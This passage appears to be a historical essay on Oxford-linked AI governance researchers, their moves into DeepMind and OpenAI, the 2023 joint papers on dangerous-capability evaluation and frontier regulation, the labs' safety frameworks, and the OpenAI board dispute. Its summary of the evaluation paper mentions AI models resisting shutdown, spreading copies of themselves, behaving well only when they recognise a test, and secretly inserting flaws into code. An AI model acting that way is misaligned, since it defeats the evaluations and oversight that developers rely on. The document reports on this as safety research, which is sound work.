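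The university has said little in public about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had decided on the closure after such a review. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, quoted a spokesperson who called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team. Both statements praised FHI's contribution but gave no reason for closing it. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He said he had asked whether the 1996 email played any part and was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

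The closure came almost three years after Dafoe and GovAI left, so it cannot have caused their departure. The earlier restrictions could have, but Dafoe did not mention them when he later explained his move.

### Dafoe's reasons for joining DeepMind

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that before the move he was informally advising Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg, another of its founders, on the safety, governance and strategy of artificial general intelligence. He had also worked on a subject that interested DeepMind, "cooperative AI", the study of how to build AI systems that can help people and machines find common ground. GovAI's list of publications for 2021 pairs his short article on it in *Nature* with a DeepMind report.

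Dafoe said he joined DeepMind because an employee understands the decisions a company faces, which an outside adviser has to guess at, and can talk to many more of the people who make them. This reasoning applied the argument of his 2020 essay to one company, which he expected to have a large influence on how advanced AI developed.

His second reason was that an adviser can strengthen decision-makers who have the right qualities, by which he meant awareness of the stakes, concern for safety, technical and organisational competence, and wisdom. He thought Hassabis and Legg were outstanding in these respects, but he was their employee when he said so, and listeners cannot check the judgement. This reason also assumes more than the first. Advising a powerful company may improve its decisions whoever wins the race to build AI, but strengthening it helps only if DeepMind's leaders are better than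 whoever would otherwise lead, and stay that way.

Dafoe's earlier academic work complicates both reasons. His doctoral research was on technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes history in ways that people's choices barely affect. He attributed this to competition. Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals must adopt it or lose ground, so people who want to change history should push where competitive pressure will not undo their work. By the same reasoning, an adviser in his job may persuade a chief executive to be careful, but the company still has competitors that are not. Private advice then matters most on decisions that barely affect the company's competitive position, and on the others it needs rules that bind competitors too. Dafoe's team came to work on both advice and rules.

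### The advertisement on the EA Forum

Dafoe led DeepMind's Long-term Strategy and Governance team, for which the company advertised several research scientist posts on the EA Forum. DeepMind wrote that the team would help the company "and the world" prepare for advanced AI by mapping the technology's long-term risks and opportunities, and by recommending actions, norms and institutions that could improve decisions about it. The company sought expertise in AI, political science, international relations, technology policy, economics, history, institutional design, ethics and philosophy.

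This was a policy research team whose posts involved research and recommendations, with no mention of dealing with legislators. The disciplines listed would also have suited GovAI's own vacancies, so a GovAI researcher could do the job without retraining.

DeepMind's choice of venue suggests that it expected to find such people there. GovAI announced its departure from Oxford on the same forum and advertised its own fellowships and research posts there. Many of the forum's readers already believed that advanced AI deserved years of preparation, so DeepMind did not have to persuade them. Most political science departments did not share that view.

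DeepMind's technical safety researchers also recruited on the forum that May, in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022), so the advertisement is not a sign of a special arrangement between Dafoe's team and his old circle. The forum seems to have been an ordinary place for DeepMind's safety-minded teams to look for staff. The advertisement does not show who applied or who got the jobs, and DeepMind may well have advertised the posts elsewhere.

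### Colleagues who came later

Two of Dafoe's colleagues later followed him to the company. At the relaunch, months after Dafoe had taken his new post, Joslyn Barnhart was GovAI's applied research lead and Toby Shevlane was about to join as a research fellow, according to GovAI.

Shevlane had a law degree from Cambridge and had worked as a judicial assistant in the Court of Appeal. His Oxford doctorate was on the risks of AI proliferation, the spread of powerful AI systems to people who might misuse them. He used the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as case studies, so he had studied as an outsider the decisions that Brundage and his colleagues were making at OpenAI. On his web page Shevlane describes himself as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Strategy and Governance team, which looks like Dafoe's team under a new name. The page must date from after April 2023, when DeepMind merged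 with Google's Brain research group and took its present name. GovAI's *Toby Shevlane* features the thesis alongside a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, one of several that Dafoe's team wrote with people outside the company. By August 2025 he had left Google DeepMind to run Mantic, a company he co-founded that uses AI to make forecasts.

Barnhart's move is harder to date. GovAI listed her as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in August 2025, and she had the same title in late 2026. She and Shevlane are the clearest examples of GovAI staff who joined DeepMind after GovAI's director, Dafoe. GovAI's other two affiliates at Google DeepMind, William Isaac and Andrew Trask, were not on its core staff at the relaunch. Only three people, including Dafoe, are therefore documented as moving from GovAI's staff to DeepMind.

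Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Jade Leung used to head his "partner team" at OpenAI, so for a time two former leaders of the same Oxford centre ran the corresponding teams at two competing labs. If the labs' governance teams thought alike in this period, the shared background is one likely cause. That background may also have made it easier for the rivals to talk to each other, which was a goal of the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

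### From long-term strategy to dangerous capabilities

The team's name changed several times, and its responsibilities grew from writing recommendations to include testing models. By July 2024 Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance. In a short biography from that month, he wrote that he oversaw dangerous-capability evaluations, risk assessment and "mitigation protocols", the steps a company takes once a test shows that a model could cause harm. He still covered strategy, policy and governance.

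Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the result had three pillars. The frontier safety staff test what large general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini can do, forecast when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and plan how to manage the risks. The forecasts matter because safeguards take time to build, and a company that starts only when a model fails a test may have to hold the model back or release it unprotected. The frontier governance staff advise on norms, regulations and institutions, with particular attention to safety. Frontier planning covers longer-term problems that more powerful systems might bring, and is the closest of the three to the original team.

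The safety work also led to Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a more concrete result than anything the institutes' former staff had achieved at OpenAI by 2020, since a framework can impose conditions on a product. It is less clear how much of the framework came from GovAI's ideas. Dafoe called his team "quite small" and said it worked with the company's AI safety, Gemini safety, alignment, responsibility and policy teams, any of which may have shaped the text. On policy, the team also worked closely with Google's own policy staff, so it could influence the company's public positions but did not control them.

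The company's description of the team to applicants changed less than the team's duties did. Google DeepMind's 2024 advertisement for a research scientist kept the line about helping the company and the world prepare for advanced AI. By 2026 the team was called Frontier Strategy and Governance, and Google DeepMind sought people with knowledge of forecasting, geopolitics, international security, political economy, technical governance and risk management, among other subjects. The list no longer included ethics and philosophy, which the first advertisement had named. The team's name no longer included "safety" either, possibly because the testing of models had moved to another team. But companies rename teams for many reasons, and the request for knowledge of risk management suggests that some of this work remained.

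### The posts Dafoe kept at GovAI

Dafoe kept a role at GovAI after he joined DeepMind, but it was a smaller one. In 2021 GovAI said that he would stay on as a co-leader. By the relaunch Garfinkel was leading the organisation, and Dafoe had become its president, advising it and working on some of its research. He also sat on its five-person advisory board with Ajeya Cotra, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Toby Ord. CSER's *Allan Dafoe*, an undated biography, also lists him as both president of GovAI and leader of the DeepMind team.

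| Date | Post at DeepMind | Post at GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Senior role, leading long-term strategy and governance | Expected to remain co-leader |
| Around the turn of 2022 | Head of the Long-term Strategy and Governance team | President and member of the advisory board |
| July 2024 | Director of Frontier Safety and Governance | Founder and trustee |
| August 2025 | Director of Frontier Safety and Governance | Affiliate |
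| Late 2026 | Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance | Affiliate |

Dafoe's own biography of July 2024 describes him as a trustee of GovAI, and the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* also calls him a board member while he was a director at Google DeepMind. Trustees share legal responsibility for an organisation, so the role carried more responsibility than that of an affiliate. He had left the board by August 2025, when GovAI listed five directors, none of them employed by a lab. It is not clear when he stopped being president. From 2021 to at least mid-2024, then, the person leading governance research at one of the main AI companies also had a formal role at one of the main institutes studying those companies.

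A reader commenting on the 2021 announcement asked how a centre co-led by a DeepMind employee would handle research on regulating AI companies. GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation and that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions. It also said that it took no money from private companies.

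## 2023: Joint papers and the labs' positions on regulating frontier AI

In February 2023, Jade Leung and Steven Adler of OpenAI organised a one-day workshop on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, together with Anne le Roux, who had helped to set up GovAI as an independent organisation. Le Roux left GovAI early that year to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). In the five months after the workshop, people from the labs and the institutes published three joint papers on how to govern the most capable models. The labs also took public positions on these questions. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and by May 2024 all three labs had published frontier safety frameworks.

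### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Toby Shevlane, who had moved from GovAI to Google DeepMind, led the paper on the workshop's subject, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). He and his colleagues argue that developers should find out what a model can do before they decide how to train, release and secure it. They define "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable political upheaval such as a war between states.

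"Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicts that such risks will appear first at the "frontier". The paper uses the word loosely, for models that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the best existing models and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A more capable model offers more ways to do harm, and researchers know less about an unfamiliar one.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities: cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation (such as whether it is in a test) and spreading copies of itself. Their rule of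 thumb is that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone used it maliciously or that it pursued harmful goals of its own.

The results should then govern what the developer does next. Before a large training run, developers would test smaller models and forecast what the bigger one will be able to do, and they would repeat the tests at intervals during the run. A worrying result should make them delay or pause training while they study the cause, change the method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, the developer's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors would all test the model. Release would be gradual, with more tests afterwards, and some models would need testing even if only the lab's own programmers used them. Shevlane and colleagues also advise developers not to promise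 customers or investors a release date for a given model, since a promised date makes it harder to pause.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether the models could spread on their own. At Google DeepMind, Mary Phuong was already running a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

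Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can miss a lot. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance, so a test at its release would have understated what it could do. A model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers might also train models to pass, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. These are good reasons to treat a bad result as more informative than a good one.

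### GovAI's expert survey

While Shevlane and colleagues were finishing their paper, GovAI surveyed specialists on what AGI labs should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports the results. GovAI invited 92 people between 26 April and 8 May, and 51 responded. They rated 50 statements, 30 compulsory and 20 optional, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The median respondent took 11 minutes.

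Twenty-five respondents worked at AI labs, a category that included Microsoft and Meta as well as the three frontier labs. Thirteen worked in academia and 13 in civil society, and respondents could choose more than one sector. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their employer, among them Dafoe, Barnhart and Shevlane. One listed Anthropic and none listed OpenAI. The named respondents also include Toby Ord, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jason Matheny and two people from Open Philanthropy.

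The average score across all the statements was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with each one. Agreement reached 98% for seven practices:

- assessing a model's risks before releasing it
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning audits by third parties
- hiring outside red teams
- restricting how people can use powerful models
- monitoring models after release
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

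Respondents gave their lowest scores, all still positive, to labs notifying one another before a release (0.4), avoiding large jumps in capability (0.6) and letting rival labs' researchers examine a model (0.7).

Lab staff agreed more strongly overall with the survey's statements (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). This may not show that the labs wanted more restraint, because Schuett and colleagues had taken many of the statements from things the labs already did or planned to do. OpenAI, for example, had already commissioned dangerous-capability tests of GPT-4. The researchers suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, since it is easier to endorse "audits" than a particular auditor with particular powers. They concede that they probably favoured experts they knew when choosing whom to survey.

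Lab staff gave less support on average to some practices that would burden labs more. They averaged 0.5 on telling a government before releasing a powerful model, compared with 1.0 for civil society and 1.5 for academics. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Lab staff were more supportive than the others of letting rival labs inspect their models. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the tests could easily have missed real ones. The pattern is consistent with lab employees preferring rules that the industry would run itself, but it does not establish that. The survey contained no statement about licences.

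### The case for regulation

In July a larger group argued that the industry could not do this alone. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The rules would therefore apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. The group thought that no model then in use had such capabilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

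Most AI regulation at the time concentrated on particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why this would leave a gap:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and users find new ones after release.
- **Deployment safety.** Developers cannot reliably stop people from getting round a model's safeguards.
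- **Proliferation.** Models spread quickly. Within a week of Meta offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, people had posted it on several websites. Stanford researchers then adapted it, for less than $600, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT.

Criminals who obtain a model this way will not follow rules about its use, so the paper calls for regulating its development too. The paper acknowledges that some researchers doubt that abilities appear suddenly. If they are right, developers could forecast danger better, but misuse and theft would remain problems.

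"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes that governments help set safety standards, learn what developers are doing through registration, reporting and whistleblower protection, and make sure developers comply. It suggests that, at a minimum, developers should assess risks, bring in outside experts, follow fixed rules for how to release a model based on its assessed risk, and monitor the model after release.

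Their examples show how the rules on release might work. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. A general assistant that could help design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape immunity, might go on sale with strict safeguards. If an assistant could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture without help, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. If testers find no severe risk but remain very unsure, the developer could release the model with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months.

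Compliance could start with voluntary certification, move on to fines and end with licences. A licence to release a model would work like drug approval. A licence to develop one would be more unusual, though the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for people who handle certain dangerous pathogens. The argument for licensing development is that somebody could steal a model before its release, and that a lab may use a model widely inside the company without selling it. "Frontier AI Regulation" considered licences justified only for the riskiest work, if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

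### Licences and incumbents

Seven weeks earlier, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone further, telling a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to withdraw the licence. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards built around dangerous-capability tests. *Frontier AI Regulation* includes every element of this plan but puts more conditions on the licences, even though OpenAI employees were among its main writers. Anderljung and colleagues cite the hearing in a footnote, where they also quote Matheny, who had left CSET and was running the RAND Corporation, a large American research organisation. He wanted a licensing regime too.

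One objection to licences is that they protect the companies that already have them, since a firm of OpenAI's size can afford lawyers, tests and audits more easily than a newcomer can. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine-learning teaching organisation fast.ai, made a broader version of this argument in a July 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which responded directly to the regulation paper. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A rule requiring that guarantee would therefore restrict the full model to a few large companies and governments, while everyone else would get limited products. If the models are as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, this would give those few enormous power. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep models open, so that many people could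 study them and build defences.

Anderljung and colleagues thank Howard for his comments and discuss much of this. They write that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse their control, and that regulators who depend on private expertise could favour industry. They suggest easing the burden on smaller firms with subsidies and an early exemption for models trained with fewer than about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. They want competition authorities to act against abuses of market dominance. To limit regulatory capture, they suggest independent experts, wide consultation, rotation of regulatory staff and "cooling off" periods before regulators can work for the companies they regulated.

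These measures might protect small firms that build on existing models or train modest ones. They do less to address Howard's main worry, since a company that wanted to compete at the frontier would still need permission, and the public would still not have the full models. Much depends on whether wide access to a dangerous capability would help attackers or defenders more. Howard expected openness to strengthen defence, but the regulation paper lists the question among its uncertainties, so it does not refute him.

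### Proposals for international institutions

National licences would not cover a model built in another country. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published the same month, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered what international bodies could add. They define advanced AI as highly capable, general-purpose systems. People can use these systems across borders, and misuse in one country can hurt others. Governments may also regulate too lightly for fear of falling behind rivals, so the worry about races between developers applies to states too.

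Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. Existing organisations could take on the work, and the authors are candid that each might fail.

| Institution | Main task | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC | Little existing research, and political pressure |
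| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | The UN's civil aviation and atomic energy agencies | Persuading states to join, and keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading benefits without spreading dangerous capabilities |
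| AI Safety Project | Gather researchers and computing power for safety work | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Getting access to models, and drawing staff away from the labs |

The governance organisation is the most demanding of these, because states would need a reason to accept its standards. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part. They note that countries refuse flights from places without international aviation certification, and could similarly refuse AI imports. Inspecting large data centres would be possible in principle, though they expect agreement to get harder as inspections become more intrusive. One precedent for the Collaborative is the Atomic Development Authority, a failed American proposal made after the Second World War. Dafoe, a co-author, had used it as an example in his 2020 essay.

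Altman had also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent at the Senate hearing. The closest later equivalent to the commission Ho and colleagues proposed was the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which reviewed the evidence for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-wrote both this paper and the one on model evaluation, chaired the report. Because governments commissioned it, it is poor evidence of any change at the labs.

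### Who wrote the papers

The three papers have 42 different authors. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind co-wrote all three, and 12 others each co-wrote two.

| Paper | Date | Authors | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | GovAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | 21 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
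| Ho and colleagues | July 2023 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The OpenAI count includes Gillian Hadfield, a Toronto professor whose main job was outside OpenAI. A disclosure in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) lists her as a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. The "others" on the regulation paper include a Microsoft executive, two lawyers from a Washington firm and a Harvard researcher who worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI.

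Each paper had at least three authors who had gone to the labs from FHI or GovAI. The regulation paper's notes credit three people with significant contributions that included writing and research: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Leung and O'Keefe of OpenAI. Lab employees were therefore a larger share of these main contributors than of the full author list. The paper also states that authorship did not mean endorsing every claim or committing an employer. In June 2023 Google told the US government that it preferred to work through existing regulators, advised by a central standards agency, instead of a new "Department of AI". Two Google DeepMind employees co-authored the regulation paper, which discussed licensing, the next month, but their co-authorship did not establish Google's position.

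### "Frontier AI" becomes a policy term

In 2023 GovAI and several governments started to use the word "frontier" for a category of AI that might need its own rules. GovAI's survey, published in May, called the companies "AGI labs". GovAI's annual report the following year called them "frontier AI companies" when describing the same survey.

The regulation paper gave "frontier AI" its most careful early definition, but institutions that adopted the term changed its meaning. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. They defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks, without mentioning danger. Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Before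 its AI Safety Summit in November, it adopted a similar definition, which covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

A definition by capability is easier to apply, because nobody has to judge in advance whether a model could help to make a weapon. Anderljung and colleagues had noted this advantage, and reported that some of them preferred such a definition. Its weakness is that a model can leave the category when better ones appear, although it is no less dangerous. Read literally, the Forum's version drops a model as soon as another matches it. The capability definition still prevailed. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which GovAI lists among Anderljung's publications, describes frontier systems as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and cites the British government's 2023 guidance on frontier AI safety. The institutes helped to spread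 the term, and then adopted a definition closer to that of the companies and the government.

The regulation paper by Anderljung and colleagues used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example of a threshold that probably exceeded the computation used to train any model to date. In October 2023 a US executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than that amount. The paper may have influenced the order, but officials could have taken the figure from the same existing estimate that the paper used.

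### The first frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and requires stronger precautions for more dangerous capabilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British summit, Anthropic highlighted its promise to pause training larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level they reached. It planned to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months to catch later improvements.

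OpenAI followed on 18 December with a 27-page draft, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Dawn (2023) reported that staff would score each model from "low" to "critical" on cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act independently. They would score it before and after adding safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower.

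OpenAI's rules are close to the regulation paper's rules linking risk to release, but they let OpenAI keep developing a model rated "high" even though it could release only models rated "medium" or below. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a model may need testing before a lab's own staff use it, because an assistant that writes the lab's code could also insert hidden flaws. The safety of OpenAI's approach therefore depends on how tightly it controls its own use of such a model.

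Google DeepMind was the last of the three labs to publish a framework, in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and promised a response plan for any model that tests suggested was near one. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. All three labs have since revised their frameworks.

| Proposal in the joint papers | Lab position and date | Main difference |
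|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities (May and July 2023) | OpenAI had GPT-4 tested before its release in March 2023; Altman asked for standards based on such tests on 16 May; all three frameworks include tests | The practice came before the papers |
| Hold back models that fail (May and July 2023) | Anthropic, 19 September 2023; OpenAI, 18 December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024, through a response plan | The labs judge their own results |
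| Independent scrutiny (May and July 2023) | Altman asked for independent audits on 16 May 2023 | No framework gave an outsider the final say over a release |
| Licences for the riskiest models (July 2023) | Altman asked for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023; Google opposed a new AI agency in June | OpenAI went further than the paper, and Google less far |
| Define frontier AI by possible danger (July 2023) | Frontier Model Forum, 26 July 2023 | The Forum used capability alone |
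| International standards and monitoring (July 2023) | Altman cited the atomic energy agency on 16 May 2023 | No lab could create such a body itself |

The frameworks adopted the proposals that a company can carry out alone. Anderljung and colleagues had called self-regulation an important first step but probably insufficient for frontier models, so a framework without a regulator to enforce it left out the main part of their argument.

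### Staff moves, joint authorship and outside events

Former institute staff may have brought these ideas to the labs. Lab employees may instead have helped write proposals that their employers already liked, or everyone may have been reacting to the same events. The dates fit a different explanation at each lab.

The movement of staff explains Google DeepMind's framework better than it explains the other two labs' frameworks. Dafoe and Shevlane had worked on AI governance at Oxford. In May 2023 they published a detailed plan for capability tests, and a year later the company adopted a framework along those lines. Dafoe was one of three people who signed the announcement. But two competitors had already published frameworks, and the company might have wanted its own whoever ran the team.

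Anthropic fits this explanation badly. It published the first framework, yet GovAI reported only one move to Anthropic in that period, by le Roux, who became a chief of staff. Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a research and testing organisation, with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. ARC was not one of the governance institutes, though it belonged to the same circle. Its founder, Christiano, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark were both co-authors of the paper on model evaluation, which appeared four months before Anthropic's policy. This is good evidence that these people shared the ideas, but weaker evidence of who had them first.

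The order of events at OpenAI doesn't clearly show who influenced whom. Altman asked for licences before the regulation paper came out, but Leung and O'Keefe may well have been drafting it when he testified. They could have persuaded him, he could have encouraged them, or they could all have got the idea elsewhere, since Matheny and others wanted licences too. A team led by Aleksander Madry, an MIT computer scientist with no post at any of the institutes, wrote the later framework. Its scoring system closely resembles the regulation paper, and Leung, O'Keefe and Brundage worked for the same company as Madry's team, but no public evidence connects them to the system.

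Outside events explain the timing of the labs' safety frameworks better than staff moves or joint papers do. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Vice President Kamala Harris called the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House on 4 May, the day before GovAI's workshop on its survey. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the November summit. Anthropic published its framework less than seven weeks before the summit, and OpenAI published its own less than seven weeks after. Political pressure gave the labs a reason to publish something, but it does not explain why they all tied safeguards to capability tests. The joint papers and ARC's work are the more likely source of that idea.

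The institutes also contributed to some of that pressure. GovAI had advised some of the officials to whom labs responded in late 2023. It reports that it wrote memos for British policymakers, lent staff to the government department responsible for AI and spoke at the summit. Anderljung had earlier advised on AI regulation while on secondment to the Cabinet Office. GovAI also reports that expert witnesses cited the regulation paper in testimony to both houses of Congress, and it links to Bengio's Senate testimony.

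## 2023–2024: The OpenAI board dispute and the departure of its governance researchers

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner of CSET and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, were advisers to GovAI. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Over the next year, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's best-known recruit from FHI, also left, and the company closed the team he had led.

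### Two directors with ties to GovAI

Brundage and his colleagues could advise Altman, the chief executive, but the directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent could appoint and replace him. The directors had a duty to put the mission of making AGI benefit everyone ahead of investors' returns.

McCauley joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered her testimony in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Toner joined in September 2021, while she was CSET's director of strategy. In announcing her appointment, OpenAI (2021) cited her knowledge of AI policy and a CSET paper in which she called for new ways of testing AI models. Altman praised her emphasis on safety.

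McCauley and Toner also joined GovAI's new advisory board that year. McCauley had been an OpenAI director for about three years by then, so GovAI seems to have recruited her from a lab's board rather than placed her on one. Toner is a better example of placement, because she came to OpenAI's board from CSET.

For about two years, both women helped oversee OpenAI while advising GovAI, an institute that studied companies like it. They remained advisers after leaving OpenAI, and by late 2026 both sat on GovAI's board of directors.

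### *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. They asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. A promise to be careful costs nothing to make, so a rival has little reason to believe it. Brundage's 2020 report had tackled the same problem by looking for claims that outsiders could check. Toner and her co-authors looked instead at "costly signals", statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to follow through. CSET's summary describes four ways to send one:

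- **Tying hands.** The sender makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, and would lose face by breaking it.
- **Sunk costs.** The sender pays at the start, for example by building facilities for testing AI.
- **Instalment costs.** The sender takes on costs that continue into the future, such as letting others verify its systems or account for the chips in its data centres.
- **Reducible costs.** The sender pays up front but can earn the money back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

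Two of the three case studies dealt with governments, and the contentious third dealt with large language models. Toner and her co-authors gave OpenAI credit for publishing a "system card" with GPT-4 that described the model's risks and what the company had done about them, but they thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product, a delay they treated as an instalment cost. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* also highlights their concern about a race to the bottom on safety.

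Brundage says his teams led the work on OpenAI's first several system cards, so the paper was praising the work of a former FHI researcher at the company. It criticized a product launch that Toner says she learned about from Twitter, even though she was a director.

According to Futurism's summary of a New York Times report, Altman reprimanded Toner in an email and complained that the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. He had a point, because directors usually make their criticisms in private, and a regulator could quote a director's published criticism against the company. But Toner had written the paper as a CSET researcher, and OpenAI had appointed her knowing that she published on AI policy. She could hardly keep writing about frontier labs without either holding back criticism of OpenAI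 or offending it.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

In an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner says that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board. McCauley was more specific in 2026, testifying that Altman had misled another director about whether she wanted to remove Toner, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

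Altman's side gives a milder account. *New report illuminates why OpenAI board said Altman "was not consistently candid"*, which draws on a New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, contrasts some directors' description of Altman as "manipulative" with a description of his attempt to remove Toner as "ham-fisted". California Insider reported that Altman said at the trial he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings.

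The paper was only part of a longer dispute. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His concerns would therefore date from about the time of ChatGPT's launch. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever approached her and that a "pattern of behavior" led to the dismissal, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge.

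Some of the other complaints were about safety procedures. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The Daily Journal reported that Toner testified she had grown used to the board not being informed.

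Axios (2023) called the paper "one source of tension", which seems about right. Toner says the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman when he tried to remove her. His reaction to the paper may still have affected the timing, because it gave the directors something they could check among themselves. Each of them knew what they had said to him about Toner, but they could not easily verify what he told them about safety approvals. Toner and McCauley have an interest in justifying a decision that failed, and Altman has an interest in making it look like a misunderstanding.

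### Altman's return and the outside review

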